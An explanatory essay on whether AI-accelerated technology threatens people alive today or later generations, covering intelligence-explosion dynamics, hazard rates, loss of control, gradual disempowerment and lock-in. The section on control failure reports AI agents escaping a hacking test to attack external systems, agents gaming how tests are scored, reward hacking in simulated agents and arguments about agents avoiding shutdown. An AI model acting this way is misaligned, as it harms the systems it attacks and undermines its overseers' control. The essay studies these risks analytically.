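# Whether AI-driven acceleration of technology threatens people alive today or future generations

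## What is in dispute, and the terms it turns on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and many researchers expect them to take over much of the rest of scientific and technical work. Some of these researchers think the resulting acceleration of technology could end in disaster, but they disagree about whom it would harm. One claim is that the disaster would come within a few decades, when a large share of the people now alive would still be living. The other is that the danger is further off, so that people today would cause the disaster or fail to prevent it, and people not yet born would suffer it. Someone can hold both claims or neither.

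Public estimates of the danger rarely separate the threat to people alive today from the threat to future generations. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These estimates cover different outcomes, since things could go very badly without human extinction. Axios notes that "doom" is a catch-all for several paths, from people using AI to make biological weapons to systems escaping human control. Readers can't tell whose lives an estimate concerns without knowing what kind of disaster it covers and when that disaster might happen.

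### Acceleration

AI-driven acceleration is a large increase in the pace of scientific and technical progress caused by AI systems doing much of the research. AI systems could do much of the research without causing such an increase.

The first step is that AI speeds up AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop: AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. If the loop is strong enough, advances that would otherwise take years take months or less. They call this an "intelligence explosion". The phrase goes back to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design even cleverer machines. Milder outcomes are also possible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) groups together cases where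 capability explodes, cases where progress is only some multiple faster, and cases where the gains soon fade.

The second step is from better AI to faster progress in every kind of technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of progress in less than a decade. They count scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances as progress, as well as machines. Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They concede that even AI that outperforms people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval all take time.

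MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years after 1925 unfolding ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. If human thought and institutions sped up equally, only the dates of events would change. They worry that thought and institutions would keep their old pace while technology sped up, as if the century had run at normal speed with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

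Acceleration bears on the dispute because it makes technologies arrive sooner. Suppose that a century of progress, starting in 2026, takes ten years. A weapon that would have appeared in 2106 at the old pace then appears in 2034. Today's adults would face dangers that would otherwise have fallen to their grandchildren, and would also get cures that would otherwise have come after their deaths.

### Kinds of disaster

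The mildest disaster under discussion is mass death on a scale with hardly any precedent. In the forecasting tournament that *The Extinction Tournament* describes, a catastrophe meant an event that kills more than 10% of the population within five years. Today that would be over 800 million people. The Black Death killed about twice that share, but over decades. In the same tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained.

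An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) argues that extinction alone makes a poor definition. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can count as a catastrophe. Some outcomes in which people survive also look about as bad, such as a nuclear war that leaves a remnant permanently at subsistence level, or a totalitarian regime that gains permanent control of the world. Greaves roughly defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, meaning the average value of its possible futures, weighted by probability. How large a fraction is partly a matter of choice; she suggests 90% but would also accept 50%.

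Lasting disempowerment belongs under this heading. Humans would survive but permanently lose the power to decide anything that matters. This could happen through an abrupt takeover by AI systems, or slowly without one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that even incremental improvements in AI can undermine human influence over the large systems on which society depends.

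Who is harmed depends on the outcome. If a disaster kills a tenth of humanity and the rest recover, most of the direct loss falls on people alive at the time. Extinction kills everyone alive and prevents any later generation from existing, and whether that second effect is a loss is a contested moral question. Disempowerment might leave the people who live through its beginning quite comfortable and do nearly all its damage to their descendants.

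### Three dates

"When will it happen?" could mean the date when developers build the dangerous system, the date after which nobody can change the outcome, or the date when the harm reaches people.

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people who plan to reduce the risk should care about the point of no return, which can come years before any AI holds visible power. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still sealed off from the world, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals, and rival developers are about to release their own versions. It is already too late to stop a takeover, even though the takeover might take years. In another, AI is still weak at everything except persuasion, but persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. In that case, the point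 of no return comes before anyone has built the dangerous system. Kokotajlo adds that there may be no single day when it happens, since people could lose influence over the future gradually over several years.

People may also fail to notice when the point has passed. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and uses AI to make itself permanent. Only its inner circle knows this, so everyone else organises resistance and keeps hoping, perhaps for as long as humanity lasts. On her preferred reading, the catastrophe happens at the takeover, even if people learn only later that the regime can't fall.

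The lag between building an AI system and feeling its effects is also uncertain. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between the arrival of an AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the day AI actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Dangers that depend on wide use of AI would come only after that gap, but an escaped system or a virus designed with AI's help could do harm sooner.

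When one person says "2035" and another says "the next century", they may not disagree, because the first may mean the last chance to act and the second may mean when people will suffer the harm. Plans for prevention have to take effect before the point of no return, but whose lives are at stake depends on when the harm occurs.

### What a lifetime covers

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put worldwide life expectancy at birth at 73.3 years in 2024 and projected 77.4 years for 2054. The median age of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people is about 31, according to IPS's *Population Age Structures of Countries* (2026). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom subtracts a median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy of about 73 and rounds the result to 40 years, which he takes as the average remaining life of people now alive.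 This rough estimate is probably a little low, because childhood deaths reduce life expectancy at birth, and people who have reached 31 have already survived childhood. It implies that the average person alive today will die in the mid-2060s.

Many forecasts about AI run to 2100, a period long enough to include both a disaster in 2040, which would mainly strike people alive today, and one in 2095, when most of the victims would be people not yet born. A forecast "by 2100" doesn't distinguish between the two. A child born in 2026 will turn 74 in 2100, so the forecast covers most of that child's expected life. Someone who is 18 now would be 92, and someone of median age would be 105. Few of today's adults will live that long, even though the United Nations expects more than half of all deaths to come at age 80 or later by the late 2050s. The UN also projects a world population of 10.2 billion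 at the end of the century, most of whom will be under 74 and so have yet to be born.

### The hazard rate

A forecast with a time window is easier to compare with a human lifetime when expressed as a hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before.

A 10% chance of disaster over 10 years is twice as large as a 5% chance over 100 years, but the yearly hazard is about twenty times as large, assuming it stays constant over each period. If the yearly hazard is h, the chance of getting through all ten years is (1 − h)¹⁰. This must equal 90%, so h is about 1.05% a year. The same calculation for a 5% chance over 100 years gives about 0.05% a year.

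Now add the person. If average remaining life is 40 years, and the yearly chance m of dying from ordinary causes is also constant, then m is 1/40, or 2.5%. (Average remaining life is the inverse of a constant yearly death rate.) Each year the person faces two ways in which the wait can end: the disaster arrives, or the person dies of something else first. The chance that the disaster wins this race is its share of the total hazard:

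h / (h + m)

With the ten-year forecast this is 1.05 / (1.05 + 2.5), or about 30%. With the hundred-year forecast it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 2.5), or about 2%. The result depends heavily on how much life a person has left.

| Average remaining life | 10% over 10 years (h ≈ 1.05%) | 5% over 100 years (h ≈ 0.05%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 40 years | 30% | 2% |
| 73 years (a newborn) | 43% | 3.6% |

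Treating the death rate and the hazard of disaster as constant simplifies both. Real death rates rise steeply with age. The constant hazard is the more doubtful assumption, because the forecast covered only ten years and the formula extends the same hazard indefinitely. Most of the 30% comes from that extension. If the danger ended after the tenth year, the average person's chance of experiencing the disaster would be about 9%.

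AI risk may be uneven over time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) adopts Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, and step risks, which spike around a single event. Asteroid strikes are a state risk, and a constant hazard rate describes them well. McAleese classes the creation of the first superintelligent AI as a step risk. On this view, the danger jumps when the system appears and then stops growing, either because the catastrophe has happened or because a system with safe goals protects humanity from further ones. The assumption that such a system could provide this protection is debatable.

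If the risk does spike, the timing of the spike matters more to people alive today than the total risk. A 5% risk over the coming century exposes the average person alive today to a risk of more than 4% if all of it falls in the first decade, and to almost none if it all falls in the last.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger. The paper traces much of their disagreement to four questions: how long AI will take to far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond. These are all factual questions about what will happen. They may be hard to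 settle, but answering them doesn't require a view about the moral standing of future people.

Judging how bad an outcome would be raises moral questions. One is whether wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later, which is the issue behind discount rates. Another is whether it is a loss if people who could have lived never exist. These two questions are independent, since someone might refuse to discount the suffering of people in 2200 and still deny that an empty world in 2200 would wrong anybody. On the second question, Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which considers the interests of existing people, from an impersonal one, which also considers all the generations that may or may not come to exist. Greaves notes that people dispute whether premature extinction would be enormously bad, or even bad at all, and that those who doubt it may still regard a permanent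 totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe.

Suppose two people accept the ten-year forecast, with its constant hazard. A 30% chance that the average living person meets the disaster is alarming whether or not the unborn count, though a moral disagreement could change how much worse than alarming they consider it. Now suppose they accept the hundred-year forecast instead. If one counts only people now alive, a 2% chance spread over a lifetime is one serious risk among others, but if the other counts later lives equally, most of what matters lies in the remaining 98%, where the disaster comes after today's people have died. They agree on the facts but may still want different policies. Better evidence could settle a different dispute, between two people who agree that every future life counts in full but disagree about whether the disaster will come in 2035 or 2150.

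## The argument that disaster would come within decades

People who expect a disaster within the lifetimes of those now alive mostly rely on a chain of four claims:

1. AI systems will soon do most of the research that improves AI.
2. This will compress decades of scientific and technical progress into a few years.
3. The resulting AI systems, or the weapons they help people make, will outrun human control and human institutions.
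4. The outcome could be a catastrophe for everyone alive at the time.

Each claim builds on the ones before it, so modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a 41% chance. At 50% each, the combined chance falls to 6%. A disaster could also happen even if some of the claims are false. For example, a terrorist could cause one with an engineered virus without a century of progress taking place in ten years.

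### Will AI do most AI research?

Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported a month later that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* includes both reports. It summarizes a September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, including Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The paper also cites Anthropic's count of approved code. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that AI's share of this code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

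The companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. People also still do a good deal of the work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), humans had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps.)

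If AI does 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% takes as long as before, research goes 1/0.74 times as fast, or about 1.35 times. AI would have to take over half of the work to double the pace, and 90% to increase it tenfold. This calculation is rough, because AI also helps people with the work they still do. But it may explain why Anthropic, in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, reported no sustained doubling of its pace even though the automated share of the work had risen steeply.

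METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each system's "time horizon". This is the length of task that the system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* in early 2025, the horizon was doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though METR later cut its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

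A three-month project takes about 500 working hours, which is five doublings from 16 hours. AI systems would reach that length in late 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in early 2029 if it doubles every seven. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations that point to mid-2028. All of these dates assume the trend continues beyond the range METR can currently measure, and a company would be unlikely to give a three-month project to a system that fails half the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that test tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real researchers have to choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and wait days for results.

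Experts disagree about what AI's growing role in research means. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. According to its report, some observers see a sign that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

The timetable could be delayed by many years and still fall within the lifetimes of most people now alive. Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton thinks AI may not match Albert Einstein in the next few years but expects to see "things like that" within about 20 years.

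### Will decades of progress fit into a few years?

Whether automated research speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research, which researchers call r. This is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort ever put into it doubles.

Write A for the efficiency of the software and I for the total research effort so far, so that A = Iʳ. Once AI does all the research, the effort added each year is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. It follows that the growth rate of A is proportional to

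A^(1 − 1/r)

If r is below 1, the exponent is negative, and growth slows as the software improves. If r is 1, growth is steady. If r is above 1, every improvement makes the next one come sooner. Forethought, the research group that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, says r depends on how quickly the easy discoveries run out and on how much researchers working in parallel get in each other's way.

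Chan and colleagues cite historical estimates from three areas of AI research that put r between about 1.2 and 1.9, according to 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an account of the paper on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In the simple model above, the software has to double about 20 times before progress is ten times as fast if r is 1.2, but only seven times if r is 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with full automation and returns like these, AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

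A shortage of computing power may limit this acceleration. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and a company can copy its software more easily than its chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how far research labour can replace computing power. In its baseline model, the two are substitutes, so more research labour can make up for scarce chips. In a second model, which accounts for the scale of the most advanced AI models, they are complements, so a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would achieve much less than their number suggests.

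The time each round of improvement takes may also limit the acceleration. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can head for infinity at a finite date only if the "generation time", the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. Training a large model currently takes three months or more, according to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). Ord also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. The argument for a disaster within decades doesn't depend on infinite growth, since a tenfold speed-up would already fit a century of technological progress into one decade.

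To show how faster progress in AI could speed up progress in medicine or weapons, MacAskill and Moorhouse add up human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If the trends of early 2025 continued, AI research effort would grow 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a system of a given ability fell about tenfold each year and the computing power available for running systems grew about 2.5-fold. This growth barely affects the total while AI does little of the world's research, but it dominates once AI contributes as much as all human researchers. They think AI will probably reach that point within two decades, and possibly much sooner.

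They calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold. This estimate allows for duplicated work and for easy discoveries running out. They give a self-sustaining loop of software improvement only about an even chance, but their conservative scenario doesn't depend on one. In that scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, but AI research effort still grows ten-million-fold over the next decade.

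This calculation is weakest in its treatment of slow physical work such as drug trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for the delay by multiplying the research effort required by ten, but that figure is a guess, and more thinking cannot shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years. They reply that AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and design the remaining ones far better. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth even if medicine made no progress.

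That last reply may be enough to defend the estimate, but it should worry people alive today. Developing cyberweapons takes little more than computing, while new medicines have to go through trials. If a century of progress were concentrated in fields that don't need slow experiments, some of the dangers could arrive decades earlier while many of the cures took as long as before.

There is little sign of an explosion yet. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Exame reports that Chan and colleagues agree the explosion hasn't begun but think the newest systems are probably close to the turning point. It is hard to tell from current data whether an explosion is close. On the rough calculation above, automating the first quarter of the work adds about a third to the pace of research, while going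 from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. A company on its way to an explosion could therefore look much the same in 2026 as one about to get stuck on the last tenth of the work.

The best-known attempt to date the whole chain of events from AI progress to disaster is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. In one of its two endings, AI systems wipe out humanity with biological weapons around 2030. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland later graded the scenario's forecasts for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. If that pace continued, the events forecast for late 2027 would happen around mid-2029.

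### Will control fail?

Rapid progress could overwhelm institutions even if every AI system did what its users wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis negotiations and later wrote that if the government had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course. Chan and colleagues worry that pandemics caused with AI's help and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure could arrive before society has adapted. According to GovAI, they also think a modest lead in AI could become a decisive one, and that the mere prospect of this could provoke an international conflict.

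People disagree more about whether AI systems would themselves turn against humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. They expect a system much cleverer than people to pursue whatever goals it ended up with and to take resources that people need to live. Nobody could learn from the mistake, they argue, because the first failure would kill everybody.

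Small versions of the problem are well known. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes a simulated agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that such cases support Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion. The usual argument connecting the two is "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so almost any capable agent will seek it. Thorstad thinks this idea conflates three claims, each stronger than the last: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will therefore seek power, and that it will seek so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money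 would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Only the third claim implies catastrophe, and he finds no good argument for it.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which is based on counting the goals an agent might have. Suppose that shutting down leads to one permanent state, while staying on gives the agent a choice of three others. If the four states have different values, assigned at random, the shutdown state is the best one only a quarter of the time, so the agent usually does better by avoiding shutdown.

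Thorstad replies with what he calls the Dreamland Problem, in which the shutdown state is replaced with, say, a hundred connected states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting, most agents will now choose to count sheep forever. If this sounds absurd, it is because a sensible agent would see that the hundred states are much the same, in which case counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour in the original argument too. Thorstad also objects that training doesn't assign values at random. There are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the street, but that doesn't mean a person who helps her came close to robbing her.

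This is a strong objection to the theorem, but his case against the argument from training failures is weaker. He argues that language models, unlike the tomato agent, understand what people want. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. But Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what a system will do, and a system can understand what people want without acting on it.

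The incidents of 2026 are better evidence on this point than a conversation with a chatbot. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills reached the internet without authorisation, and some attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported that about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI discovered its agents' role only after the attack ended, and then moved to contain them. TVN24's *Eksperci AI ostrzegają przed "eksplozją inteligencji". Apel do rządów* reports that an OpenAI model also broke into websites of the Australian health system and several US agencies. It adds, citing Axios, that experts at OpenAI and Anthropic are looking into tens of thousands of cases of "problematic" actions by systems in development.

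So agents far more capable than GPT-4o can ignore their developers' limits, together and in large numbers. The incidents also show that a leading company may not notice in time. They don't show agents trying to gain lasting power over people. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. Their task was hacking, so breaking into computers was an alarming extension of it. In Thorstad's terms, these agents sought access because it helped them with a goal, which is very different from seeking to disempower humanity.

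Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different reason for doubting that control will fail. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that new AI abilities take a long time to affect the world outside the laboratory, because researchers have to invent methods, companies have to build products on them, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They expect the whole transformation to take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. They also think ordinary precautions such as monitoring, audits and restricted access can keep people in charge.

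This is a good reply to fears that depend on wide use of AI, such as AI systems running most of the economy. It is a weaker reply to dangers that begin inside an AI company, where new tools spread in months. Anthropic's automated share went from 1% to 26% while most hospitals and courts had barely changed their routines. The Hugging Face attack also got past the sort of precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They could answer that engineers learn from accidents in every technology, and that contained failures lead to better precautions. That answer depends on failures staying small enough to learn from, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they will.

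Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that change will take decades, people alive today would not necessarily be safe. They have about 40 years left on average, so a dangerous technology that took 25 years to spread would still reach most of them.

### Would everyone alive be harmed?

Chan and colleagues write that, at the extreme, losing control of AI could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Only extinction would necessarily kill the people alive at the time. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes several meanings of "disempowerment" and argues that many of them fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Showing that AI will take power from humans therefore does not establish that it will kill them.

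An AI system that killed everyone would also need something else to run the power stations and make the chips, and robots can't do this yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that today's general-purpose robots are about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person. They expect automated industry to start fairly gradually, because people will have to help build the first sophisticated robots. Until machines can maintain themselves, an AI system trying to keep itself running would have a reason to keep people alive. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI and robots can replace nearly all skilled labour, industry could grow without human workers, and that reason would disappear. Even before then, it would not restrain a terrorist, or an AI system that misjudged how much it depended on people.

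Some researchers think the danger is close. Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" that humans would soon lose control of AI, with disastrous, irreversible results. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports his warning that this could kill most people. He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risk. His change of mind carries some weight because he had been more optimistic, but it is one expert's judgement about an unprecedented event.

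### The calls to slow down

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that AI's improvement of itself "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

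Chan and colleagues, writing in a personal capacity, published their paper on 28 September. They warn that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." They want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and to make the companies report how much of their research AI does. They also propose a limit on how fast AI's capabilities can grow, and the option to shut down dangerous experiments. They admit that badly designed rules could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. Stan notes that OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models by the time the paper came out.

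The heads of AI companies have mixed motives when they talk about danger. Warnings make their products sound powerful, and shared limits would help keep competitors from overtaking them. A pause in training is more convincing than an essay, because the company loses money and time. Still, OpenAI paused after its agents had misbehaved, so the pause is better evidence that its safeguards were inadequate than that an intelligence explosion is near.

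Some of the proposals don't depend on the whole argument. Auditors and reporting rules would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because both would help people notice ordinary accidents as well as the start of an explosion. A speed limit is harder to justify, since it would also delay benefits. Chan and colleagues think automated research could bring medical cures forward by years, and some people alive today will die without those cures.

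## Disasters that are set in motion now and fall on later generations

The disasters feared within decades, such as an engineered pandemic or AI systems that turn on people, would be hard to miss. Some researchers worry more about changes that would look like success for years. People would hand work and decisions to AI because it made them richer, and their children or grandchildren would be unable to take either back.

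### Losing influence a little at a time

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments mostly serve people because they can't run without them. Firms need workers, workers spend their wages, and firms make what those workers want to buy. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Votes and boycotts matter too, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more.

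Kulveit and colleagues expect ordinary competition to end human control of the economy. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments will outperform one that waits for human approval, so the slower company has to copy it or shrink. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or anyone planning the result. People might even welcome the early years. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all. Meanwhile, firms and students stop investing in skills that AI will soon make worthless, which leaves fewer people able to take the work back.

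Governments would then need their citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their people because they hardly tax them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in the same position. Automated police wouldn't refuse orders, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it began. Fixing one part of the system could also weaken another. If the state replaced lost wages with a basic income, for example, people would depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

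Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. If relative disempowerment lasted for several decades, only later generations would face absolute disempowerment.

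Kulveit and colleagues give no date after which the process becomes irreversible, and they list such thresholds as a question for further research. Their argument suggests that people can reverse the process as long as a strike, a tax revolt or an uprising would hurt whoever is in charge, and that they lose this ability once machines do the work and provide security.

The process might not take generations. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. In most of those cases he expected the last humans to die between 2040 and 2050, when most people alive today would otherwise still be living.

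Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the processes that make the problem worse and leave out those that would slow it down, such as public resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička thinks resistance could be stronger this time because many of the workers at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. He also doubts that the whole world would end up in the same condition, since the European Union, China and the United States govern AI so differently.

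His historical cases are not very reassuring, because he concedes that the machine-breaking often had only short-lived effects, and the factories spread anyway. Kulveit and colleagues also counter the point about national differences, arguing that a country that gives up some of AI's economic benefits to protect its citizens' influence will fall behind, so the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least say. Jedlička is more convincing when he argues that the change would not be smooth. But a violent struggle over automation would harm people alive today, even if they won it for their descendants.

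### Small failures that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which one extremely powerful system causes a catastrophe, from "accumulative" risks, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

Her example takes place in 2040. By then fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch almost everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this would end civilisation on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order, and each government is too busy with its own crisis to help the others. Regional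 conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

In this scenario, collapse becomes inevitable before the blackout, possibly without anyone noticing, because each crisis leaves society less able to deal with the next. Most people alive today would still be alive in 2040 and would be among the victims. But Kasirzadeh offers the scenario as an illustration, not a forecast. The same build-up could take a century, in which case the people who tolerated the early harms would die before the collapse.

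Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that societies now depend on each other far more, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. This interdependence explains why a collapse might spread, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Another objection is that nobody could keep track of so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh takes this as a reason to watch for warning signs across sectors, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't show how likely the collapse is.

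Jedlička also criticises her for leaving out resistance. This is a little unfair, because she does describe citizens resisting surveillance. In her account, governments respond with more surveillance, so the resistance makes things worse.

### Lock-in

A disaster could also consist of things staying as they are. Lock-in means that some state of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to change. People also use the word for milder cases, such as Jedlička's example of the width of railway tracks, which Britain settled by law in 1846. A determined government could have changed the width later, but it would have been very expensive.

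Regimes usually end because rulers die, their successors want something different, or soldiers change sides. AI might remove these causes, because software doesn't age and an institution could keep many identical copies of an AI system and correct any that drifted from the others. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly and to build institutions that competently pursued those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

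A lock-in of this kind might begin when a government, company or alliance gained such a lead that nobody could overrule it, then handed enforcement to AI systems with fixed goals. Before that handover, a rival or a mutiny could still undo its rule. *What is lock-in* gives physicist Jess Riedel's definition of the end state, in which a single AI decision-maker stands above every other authority in the world and its values never change.

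The people who set up such an order might be happy with it, since they would have chosen its values. Their descendants would have to live by those values even if they came to find them monstrous. If the great powers of 1700 had been able to make their values permanent, slavery might still be legal.

Holden Karnofsky used the idea of societies that stay stable for billions of years in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he named it as one of the weakest parts of that argument. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and admitted that no in-depth technical report supported it. The 40-page *AGI and lock-in* later filled some of that gap, but its central claim is about what technology would make possible, not how likely anyone is to do it. Global lock-in also needs a single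 winner, because rival powers can upset each other's plans. Jedlička's point about countries going different ways is therefore a stronger objection to lock-in than to gradual disempowerment.

### Dangers that come once and dangers that return

Lock-in, like the arrival of the first superintelligent AI, is a one-off danger (a step risk), while nuclear war is a recurring one (a state risk). Kasirzadeh's build-up differs from both because the yearly danger grows as damage accumulates.

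A recurring risk of 0.1% a year adds up to a 4% chance of disaster over the next 40 years but 39% over 500 years, so later generations bear most of the risk.

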